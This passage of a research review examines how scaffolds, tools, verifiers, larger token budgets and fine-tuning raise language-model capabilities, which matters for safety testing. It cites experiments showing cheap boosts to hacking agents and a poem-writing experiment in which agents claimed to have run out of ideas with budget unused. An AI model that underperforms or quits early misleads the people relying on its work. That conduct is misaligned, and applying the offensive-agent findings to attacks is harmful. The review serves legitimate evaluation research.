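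Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the third step often requires a model that nobody has trained. They therefore searched published papers for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller one's is a lower bound on the gain, because the extra compute wasn't enough to match the technique.

Toolformer was a version of GPT-J that could use tools. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations, and training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On question answering it outscored OPT-66B, which was trained with about seven times as much compute as GPT-J. It showed no significant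 gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

The second case comes from Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics word problems. They then fine-tuned the model to predict which solutions were correct, and called the result a verifier. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions, and the one the verifier rated highest was used as the answer. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had been fine-tuned on the same problems to give correct answers. Both were versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on the same amount of text at every size, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio of the two models' training compute at 26, which fits a smaller model of 6.7 billion parameters (exactly 6 billion would give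 29). Writing and rating 100 solutions took about 200 times as much compute as writing one.

The third case is a scaffold called Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, which lets a model write code, test it, reflect on errors and explore several continuations as branches of a tree. GPT-3.5 with this scaffold outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Common estimates put training compute at 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so by these estimates the scaffold improved performance as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. The scaffold explored up to eight levels, tried five options at each and called the model twice per option, so a problem could take 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls. Anyone could put GPT-4 in the same scaffold, so GPT-3.5's lead was not a lasting one.

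| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20 on three kinds of test, none in translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Verifier | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 in programming | none | 80 times |
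| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | about 5 in science, over 67 in harder mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues summarize their survey with a typical range of 5 to 30 for the gain on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning was cheap, but running costs varied widely, and how much they matter depends on the user. Someone who wants to solve one problem can easily pay for 80 calls, but a company answering millions of questions a day may not be able to pay for that many on each one.

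### Why a large ratio can mean little

Suppose a benchmark score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A technique that adds d points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(d/s). If s is 10, a technique that adds 5 points has a gain of about 3. If s is 2, the same 5 points give a gain of about 316. A large compute-equivalent gain may therefore come from a powerful technique or from a benchmark on which extra training compute raises scores only slightly.

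Davidson and colleagues used this kind of calculation when they had no suitable pair of models. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with plain prompting, after roughly ten times as much training compute. LATS scored 71, against 32 for an earlier scaffold called ReAct, a difference of 39 points. They assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would add 15 points, and so estimated the gain at 10^(39/15), or about 400. Two data points can't test this assumption, because a straight line fits any two points. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90. They call the estimate very uncertain and report the gain as over 10 in their main results.

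The same method gave an estimated gain of 1,700 on a set of difficult mathematics problems for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific papers. The estimate rose to 1.2 million when Minerva also generated many answers to each problem and selected the most common one. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high.

The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on which models are compared. The figure of over 9 came from the PaLM family, whose largest model was undertrained for its size. An appendix repeats the calculation with newer Anthropic models that were probably better trained. The gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without chain of thought, so the ratio was meaningless. The newer comparison included fewer mathematical tasks, which probably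 explains part of the difference. Still, a reader who saw only the main table would greatly overestimate the technique's general effect.

The choice of results also pushes the estimates up. Researchers tend to test a new technique where it works well, and are more likely to include a larger model for comparison if it makes their technique look good. When several pairs of models were available on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the pair with the highest ratio. A figure such as "over 20" is a cautious lower bound for one test, but a poor guide to the average task. InstructGPT is the extreme case, because its gain of over 3,900 is for human preference, which its developers had trained it to improve on.

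The unit cannot measure the gain from some scaffolds, including some of those that matter most for dangerous capabilities. Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system could search for a procedure, write code for a liquid-handling robot and synthesise several substances. A bare language model cannot operate a robot however long its developer trains it, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another in such cases, but they had little data to do so.

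A single ratio also applies to only one model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of pretraining methods, treats the gain as a function f(C) of compute, so a new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. If f rises with C, a gain of 10 measured on a small model understates the benefit to a large one. For *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI measured the effects of pretraining methods directly by training small versions of GPT-2 with and without each one. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes no such experiments, and they avoid extending its figures to larger models.

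### How gains combine

On the same collection of mathematics word problems, chain-of-thought prompting was estimated to help as much as multiplying training compute by over 9, and the verifier as much as multiplying it by over 26. Using both would multiply these gains, to over 234, only if they were independent. They probably overlap, because the solutions that the verifier rated were about 200 tokens long and probably already contained written-out reasoning. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish in this way when several techniques serve the same task. They had too little data to test this, because few researchers report results for techniques both separately and together.

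AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, is one of the exceptions. Its developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a model with a billion parameters and gave it 1,000 candidate programs per problem. The share of problems solved started at 6.7% and went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. The fourth and fifth techniques account for nearly all of the improvement, and three others coincided with a slight fall. A developer who multiplied six separately measured gains would have expected far more. Together, the techniques still helped more than a sixfold increase in training compute, since a 300-million-parameter model with all six beat the larger model with none.

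Minerva's results suggest that the task also affects how two techniques combine. Adding a majority vote to the fine-tuned model raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on a fairly easy set of word problems, but from 67 to 2,400 on a harder set. These figures come from the same doubtful straight-line fits, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, there is no reason to expect one rule for combining gains to hold everywhere, and nobody has established an upper limit on what a large collection of techniques could add.

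### What developers now build in before release

The survey's most serious limit for questions about released models is that most of its comparisons start from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, with little training beyond pretraining. Developers have since made many of the surveyed techniques, including instruction-following, tool use and written-out reasoning, part of their normal post-training. Current reasoning models, for example, already think step by step without being told to.

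The table therefore shows the gains people had found for models from 2020 to 2023, and doesn't measure how much a model released today could still gain. Its largest figure, for instruction following, comes from a technique that almost every developer now applies before release. This matters for anyone who uses the survey to set the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommend, and for forecasts that measure gains in the same unit, such as Eli and Joel's in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*.

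The best-known later estimate in that unit comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which covers the step from ordinary models to reasoning models. Epoch AI's researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. They used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on a test of doctoral-level science questions. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

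Because users could run Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, Epoch AI could divide the gain between training and longer thinking. It found that the two contributed about equally, which would mean a factor of roughly three each if the total is ten. Users can adjust only the thinking, and Anthropic already offered that setting at release. The division assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unconfirmed. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks examined.

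Data on released models in different scaffolds come closer to measuring gains after release. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analyses results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tasks such as programming and web browsing. Most models ran both in a general scaffold and in one designed for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The paper equates this saving with two years of progress, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year.

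The benefit varied a good deal, though. One scaffold for scientific programming made every model cheaper and more accurate, whereas another, for general research questions, helped some models and harmed others. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model, after adjusting for cost and benchmark. That comparison probably favours scaffolds, because most of them appear on only one benchmark. The statistical model can therefore fit each scaffold's effect to that benchmark, but it fits a single effect for each model across many benchmarks. The data also don't follow scaffolds over time, so they cannot show how much room for improvement is left.

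### An audit of which models researchers test

Published evaluations can also make gains seem more surprising than they were if the researchers tested already outdated models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how common this is in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. They used a language model to sort 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task.

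Gringras and Salahshoor use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-5 is set at 150 on the scale, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the strongest model available to the public at the time. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. An earlier version of the audit gave a median of 10.85. Starace (2026) repeats that figure in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, along with a total of 4,766 papers, which is the number whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve.

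According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A gap of 10.45 points therefore equals about 16 months of progress at the earlier pace and about 8 months at the later one.

The median gap of 10.45 points is much less certain than the number of papers behind it suggests, because it depends heavily on when the tests took place. Only 18% of the papers with full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52 points, or about three months at the recent pace. Researchers who report dates may be more careful in choosing models, so the true median could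 well be higher than 3.52.

In 983 papers from 2025 and 2026, the strongest model was from the GPT-3.5 generation or earlier, and the median gap for these papers was over 29 points. Across all scored papers, 17% included the best model available at the time.

None of this measures how well researchers elicited the abilities of the model they tested. A team would have a gap of zero if it gave the best available model one careless prompt, and a large gap if it built an excellent scaffold around GPT-3.5. The use of an outdated model is also not evidence of gains after release. Someone who reads that "AI" cannot diagnose a disease, and then sees a newer model do it, could have avoided the surprise by testing the newer model.

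The audit's evidence on elicitation covers only what researchers reported. Among 524 papers with full text whose main model could reason at length, 21% stated whether they had turned reasoning on. About 6% of the papers on models that could use tools mentioned whether the model had any, although 72% described their prompts. Researchers may have provided tools without mentioning them, so these figures show how rarely a reader can judge the elicitation, but not how weak it was.

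Gringras and Salahshoor also try to illustrate the combined effect of nine downgrades on a benchmark of real software problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% in a strong configuration, and the downgrades reduce this to an estimated 9.9%. Published results on the same benchmark directly support three of the downgrades, but each of those also replaces the model with an older one. The other six are estimates based on the nearest available comparisons. The illustration therefore doesn't separate the effect of weaker elicitation from the effect of older models.

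## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model fixed

Results pooled from separate papers mix the effect of a technique with differences in models, tasks and effort. A controlled experiment avoids much of this problem by running one model on the same tasks several times and changing only its scaffold or computing budget. Researchers who repeat the experiment on weaker and stronger models can also see whether the gain shrinks as models improve. If it does, the argument from elicitation will weaken with each generation of models.

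### An early experiment with GPT-4

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, published an experiment of this kind in March 2024. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing a faulty server, building a small web service or answering a hard science question using the web. In a basic scaffold that could only run commands and Python code, the base model scored 5% (±2 points) and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30% (±6). METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and trained a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38% (±6).

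Most of the rise from 5% to 38% is weak evidence about surprises after release. The first two scores differ because of training that OpenAI did partly before it released GPT-4 in March 2023 and partly between March and June. METR estimated that this training added 26 points before rounding, across both periods. Only the gain from the second period came after release, and OpenAI could test the updated model before shipping it. Outsiders working on a finished model added the last 8 points. That gain was not statistically significant, and given the margins of error, the true effect could have been zero or about twice as large.

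METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model that its developer has already trained competently as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its results probably exaggerate OpenAI's contribution. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's paid service, and someone with the weights might have achieved more. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. Testers who use a ready-made scaffold can therefore underestimate a model's abilities.

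### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace ran a larger comparison in 2026 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models from three companies attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, each three times in each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

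ReAct is a basic action loop with no separate planning stage. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model drafts a plan, carries it out with tools, then checks the answer and can send it back for more work. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without using tools, and a fresh copy of the model follows that plan.

| Model, on Level 2 | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap if faulty runs count as failures |
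|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points |

The 28-point gap for Opus is the largest in the experiment, but it falls to 14 points if runs cut short by a software fault are counted as failures rather than excluded. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its published software could not interpret. This ended 314 runs early, all on Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. The fault struck when a model was fetching web pages, so the affected runs may have involved harder questions. Excluding them may therefore make the planning scaffolds look better than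 they are, while counting them as failures penalizes the scaffolds for a bug they did not cause.

The scaffolds also had different tools, although Starace had meant to keep them equal. ReAct had a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's Level 2 scores differ by only 1 to 4 points between the two scaffolds with the same tools, depending on how faulty runs are treated. Much of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools, and little from the structure of the loop. This makes no difference to someone trying to get more out of Opus, because choosing tools is part of building a scaffold, but it makes the experiment poor evidence for elaborate planning.

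Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller in normal use, with reasoning on. Even with reasoning off, GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 points across scaffolds on Level 1 and 6 on Level 2.

Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data, which makes the study a small test of whether scaffold effects are foreseeable. Only the first fully held, that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on Level 1. Starace also expected the planner-actor-rater scaffold to beat ReAct on Level 2, but it clearly did so only for the Claude models. The third prediction was that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents, and it did not. The fourth, that more capable models would depend less on the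 scaffold, failed because Opus gained the most on Level 2. Starace foresaw that there would be a sizeable effect, but not which models and tasks would show it.

The evidence against the fourth prediction is weaker than it looks. On Level 1, excluding the faulty runs, the gap shrank as the Claude models became more capable, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, Haiku's scores differed by at least 20 points between the two scaffolds with equal tools, but Sonnet's and Opus's differed little. Those two scaffolds are fairly similar, though, so we can't tell from them how much planning helps compared with a plain loop.

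### A plain session against elaborate scaffolds

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) found much smaller benefits for strong models in machine-learning engineering. It used tasks from past competitions on the website Kaggle. An agent receives a dataset and has 24 hours on one graphics processor to build the best predictive model it can. Comparing its result with the human entrants' results shows whether it would have won a medal.

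The researchers added one layer of scaffolding at a time. At first the model could only write a program as text, and outside software ran it and returned any error messages. The next layer let the model read and write files and run commands itself. This produced the largest improvement in the study, and even the smaller model Gemma 4 benefited. Further layers added little. The researchers tried several strategies for choosing which earlier attempt to develop next, but none was statistically significantly better than the others, and one long session won more medals than any of them. Teams of agents did no better. When three agents worked in parallel and could broadcast messages to each other, the medal rate on 14 tasks fell from 56% to 33%.

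Brilliantov and colleagues then compared Malena, their own plain session, with four published scaffolds for this kind of work. With the open model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions, and the best of the four scaffolds won them in 47.1%. None of the four was significantly better than Malena with any of the strong models. With the weaker Gemma 4, a search scaffold called MLEvolve had a higher average than Malena, but the confidence intervals for the medal rates overlapped. This is good evidence that strong models gain little from elaborate scaffolds on these tasks, but only slight evidence that weaker models still gain. The researchers may have tuned Malena better than the other scaffolds, although they fixed bugs in those scaffolds to reduce this risk.

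Even the plain session is a scaffold, because it gives the model a command line, tools for running jobs in the background, and a short prompt to continue whenever it stops before the time is up. A developer who tests a model in such a session will probably find most of the capabilities that these more elaborate systems could reveal, but could miss many of them by testing it only in chat.

Tests of commercial products gave similar results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It measured time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 appeared to outperform METR's scaffolds, one of which is a very simple loop.

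The results depend partly on the kind of programming. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families with both a minimal scaffold and OpenCode, a full coding product. On repairing reported faults in existing software, OpenCode mainly compensated for the shortcomings of weaker models, and its advantage shrank as models improved. Public leaderboard results showed the same trend. OpenHands, another complex scaffold, beat the minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model.

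On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program from a description of its behaviour, the pattern tended to reverse, and only the more capable models could reliably use the scaffold's extra parts. Hu and colleagues added these parts separately to the minimal scaffold to find out which ones helped. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files, and sub-agents designed for the task, helped most consistently. General-purpose sub-agents and automatic compression of the record could lower the score. A combination of parts raised the scores of two strong models by 6 to 7 points. All the models ran without extended reasoning, as in Starace's experiment, so these gains may also be smaller in ordinary use.

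The choice of scaffold can make a much larger difference for small models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes how Zhao and colleagues compared six open-source scaffolds and three lightweight coding models on 100 software problems. Changing the scaffold shifted one model's success rate by up to 44 percentage points.

### Agents that stop too early

A scaffold can also raise a score by keeping the model working. In experiments from June 2026, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write instructions for a second model that composed poems. The goal was to get high ratings from a judge, also Opus 4.6, whose preferences were hidden. The instruction writer could request a limited number of ratings along the way to work out what the judge preferred.

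Two simple changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget. One was a prompt that told the agent high scores were possible and advised it to keep testing different ideas. The other was a scaffold that started a fresh copy of the agent whenever the current one submitted an answer, and gave the new copy a summary of the work so far and all the earlier results. A single sentence stating that high scores were possible raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.13 to 0.41 on the researchers' scale.

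That sentence gave the agent true and useful information, because the researchers already knew that the task could be learned. Someone trying a task that no model has done could write the same sentence but would not know whether it was true. The experiment doesn't show whether a false assurance would work as well.

Cruder ways of getting more effort from the agent failed. When the scaffold prompted the agent to work harder after each submission, it claimed in 13 of 15 runs to have run out of useful ideas, with more than half the available ratings unused on average. A system in which a manager agent divided the budget among other agents didn't help either, which is similar to what Brilliantov and colleagues found with teams.

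The doubling is consistent with the small gains in machine-learning engineering because the two experiments had different starting points. The unassisted poem agent could stop whenever it judged its work complete. Malena kept working for the full 24 hours, so a scaffold that prolonged the effort had less to add. The researchers also tested only one kind of optimization task, with an unusual goal, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks.

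### Larger token budgets

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. More recent models can make use of far more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure this on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the increase. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a criminal group may easily afford a budget that a tester considers extravagant.

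Few other domains respond as strongly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside hacking, with much larger inference budgets than usual. All six used the same simple scaffold, which summarised the record when it grew too long and let the model submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the experiment | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
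|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on the command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

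The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software figures are low because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that a tenfold increase from a lower starting point of 1 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens brought almost no gain, even though the usual budget is tiny. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an attack.

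For these figures, McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each submission was correct, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Part of the gain therefore comes from having more chances to submit a right answer, and a user without a good way to check answers couldn't fully use it.

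Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets than older ones. They solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, though they saved tokens less consistently. AISI found the same pattern in hacking tasks. It estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models of mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A tester who keeps the same token limit from one generation to the next will therefore underestimate new models by more than old ones. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

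Gains from larger token budgets follow a fairly regular curve. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examined four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but eventually each tenfold increase helped no more than independent repeated attempts would have. If a score is still rising when a test ends, a developer can use such a curve to roughly estimate what a larger budget would add, though the curve may not continue.

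### Budgets and scaffolds for hacking agents

Extra computation can help even more in longer operations. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 in two simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps in sequence to take over. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the person running the model. The gains from newer models were larger still. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the 32-step network, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model tested, completed 9.8.

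Defenders may benefit less from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work. Success on Cybench rose with spending per task, although unevenly, while more money and more tool calls brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1. This fits the pattern that larger budgets help most when the agent can tell whether it has succeeded, but two benchmarks can't show that defence in general works this way.

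A very small budget can also be enough to improve an agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with an open model, eight hours on a single advanced processor (costing less than $36), and no access to outside knowledge or a stronger model. On 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students, they raised their agent's success rate from 58% to over 80% within this budget, a relative increase of more than 40%.

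The researchers tried five methods: more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model revised after each failure, fine-tuning on its own successes, and a search for better workflows. Revising the prompt worked best. However, their baseline allows only one attempt, while the best results allow several. That comparison is fair when an attacker can try again from the same starting point, for example on a copy of a program. It is much less relevant if a failed attempt locks an account or alerts the defenders. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand, and the methods for doing that used more of the budget and helped less.

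The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, was modest even in 2025, and the challenges were easy. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence of what the same $36 would add to a leading model on a hard target. The experiment does show that a non-expert can improve a hacking agent cheaply, because the model itself proposed the changes and the challenges provided the feedback.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

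*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) disputes the view that capable models will make scaffolds unnecessary by managing their own memory and mistakes. It argues that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved, and that automated redesign of a scaffold has still brought double-digit gains to leading models. The growth in complexity is weak evidence, because Brilliantov and colleagues found that elaborate scaffolds had also spread through machine-learning engineering, where they gave strong models no advantage. The gains are better evidence, but other experiments found small ones.

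Some of the disagreement follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a scaffold repairs half of all failed steps, whichever model it contains. If steps fail independently and the task requires all of them, as in the earlier 20-step example, the same scaffold adds very different amounts to models of different ability:

| Reliability per step, without the scaffold | 20-step task, without and with | Gain | 100-step task, without and with | Gain |
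|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% and 4% | 4 points | near 0% and near 0% | under 0.1 points |
| 90% | 12% and 36% | 24 points | near 0% and 0.6% | 0.6 points |
| 98% | 67% and 82% | 15 points | 13% and 37% | 23 points |
| 99.5% | 90% and 95% | 5 points | 61% and 78% | 17 points |

On the shorter task, the gain shrinks as reliability rises from 90% to 99.5%. Over the same range, the gain on the longer task grows from almost nothing to 23 points before it starts to fall. Experiments on tasks that strong models already do well will therefore tend to show a shrinking gap, while experiments on tasks barely within their reach may show a growing one. This could explain why the gap among Claude models narrowed on Level 1 of GAIA but not on Level 2, and why Hu and colleagues found opposite trends for repairing software and writing whole programs. Since users give each new generation of models longer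 and harder tasks, a shrinking gap on old benchmarks is weak evidence that scaffolds will matter less in practice.

A better model may also need less repair from its scaffold, so arithmetic doesn't explain everything. Brilliantov and colleagues examined records of the agents' work and found that strong models already did much of what the search scaffolds would have made them do. The models kept trying unusual techniques throughout, reused earlier code and concentrated more on raising the score near the end. The researchers attribute this to post-training for coding and tool use. If they are right, developers have moved part of the gain from after release to before it, as METR's early result with GPT-4 also suggested. The scaffold would then make a smaller share of the repairs with each generation, even on long tasks.

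The measured gain depends as much on the baseline scaffold as on the model. Experiments that start with a chat window, an awkward set of tools or an agent that stops early find large gains, even with leading models. Those that start with a command line, enough time and a prompt to keep working usually find small gains, with open-ended programming as a partial exception. A 28-point gap may therefore reflect a poor starting scaffold, and a developer who already used a good one would have had much less improvement left to discover.

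The experiments suggest that the benefit of more elaborate scaffolding is shrinking for strong models on familiar tasks, though not reliably on long, open-ended ones. The benefit of larger budgets has been growing in hacking and in several other fields where an agent can check its progress. The second trend is more worrying for dangerous capabilities, because exploiting it takes money and patience but little ingenuity. It is also easier to foresee, since a tester can raise the budget in stages and see whether the score is still rising.

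## Fine-tuning experiments and models with planted hidden abilities

When a fine-tuned model passes a test that the original failed, either the released model had an elicitation overhang, meaning it already had the ability and the training uncovered it, or inexpensive further training on new data taught it the ability.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why the difference between bringing out an ability and teaching one matters for safety. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an ability a model already has. Teaching a new one takes more information, so the barrier is higher and more predictable. Scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, because a model with a hidden ability can start from the same score as a model that lacks it, and both improve with training.

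Donoway and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much a model has to learn. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer, which in bits is −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer. They subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples from each recorded loss, then add up the differences. Suppose a model starts by guessing evenly among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question. If one example is enough for it to answer every later question correctly, the total is 2 bits. If it needs 1,000 examples, and its loss falls steadily from 2 bits to zero over them, the total is about 1,000 bits.

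In real models, a few bits from one example can often unlock a large part of the model's best performance when training draws on existing knowledge, according to *Bits That Count*. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. A hundred weights can store little of a new skill, so most of that improvement probably came from abilities the model already had.

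### Accessible support

A language model gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability, so in a strict sense a base model can already produce any answer. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a more practical criterion called accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget for sampling, search and training. Further training is elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creation if it enlarges the set.

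They distinguish four regimes, illustrated here with invented success rates:

| Regime | Base model's success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | What further training can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | 60% | almost 100% | make a common behaviour reliable |
| Tail reweighting | 1% | 47% | make a rare behaviour common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | one in 10 billion (ten steps at 10% each) | almost zero | succeed only with help along the way, such as search or credit for partial progress |
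| Unsupported | zero | zero | nothing, without new information or tools |

Tail reweighting is the easiest to mistake for a new ability. Li and Liu consider training that rewards good answers but penalizes departures from the base model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer y a probability proportional to p(y) × e^(R(y)/β), where p(y) is the base model's probability, R(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model is right 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then raises the success rate to about 2.7% if β is 1, 60% if β is 0.2, and over 99% if β is 0.1. Someone who compared one answer from before training with one from after would probably think the model had learned something new, even though the base model already answered correctly 1% of the time.

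Reweighting doesn't help with the ten-step problem in the table. Training usually samples a modest number of answers to each problem, and if none is right, there is no reward to learn from. But if a checker can confirm each step separately, a search needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total, instead of ten billion.

Li and Liu ran no experiments. Their boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one depends on the budget, since a behaviour too rare for a tester to see may be easy to obtain for a group that makes far more attempts. This is awkward for a theory of what a model knows, but it suits safety testing, where testers need to know what a particular attacker could obtain. They also argue that the name of the training method doesn't show whether it created an ability or elicited one. Imitating examples can create an ability if the examples contain something the model could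 not have produced, and reinforcement learning may only elicit an existing one.

### Reinforcement learning compared with many attempts

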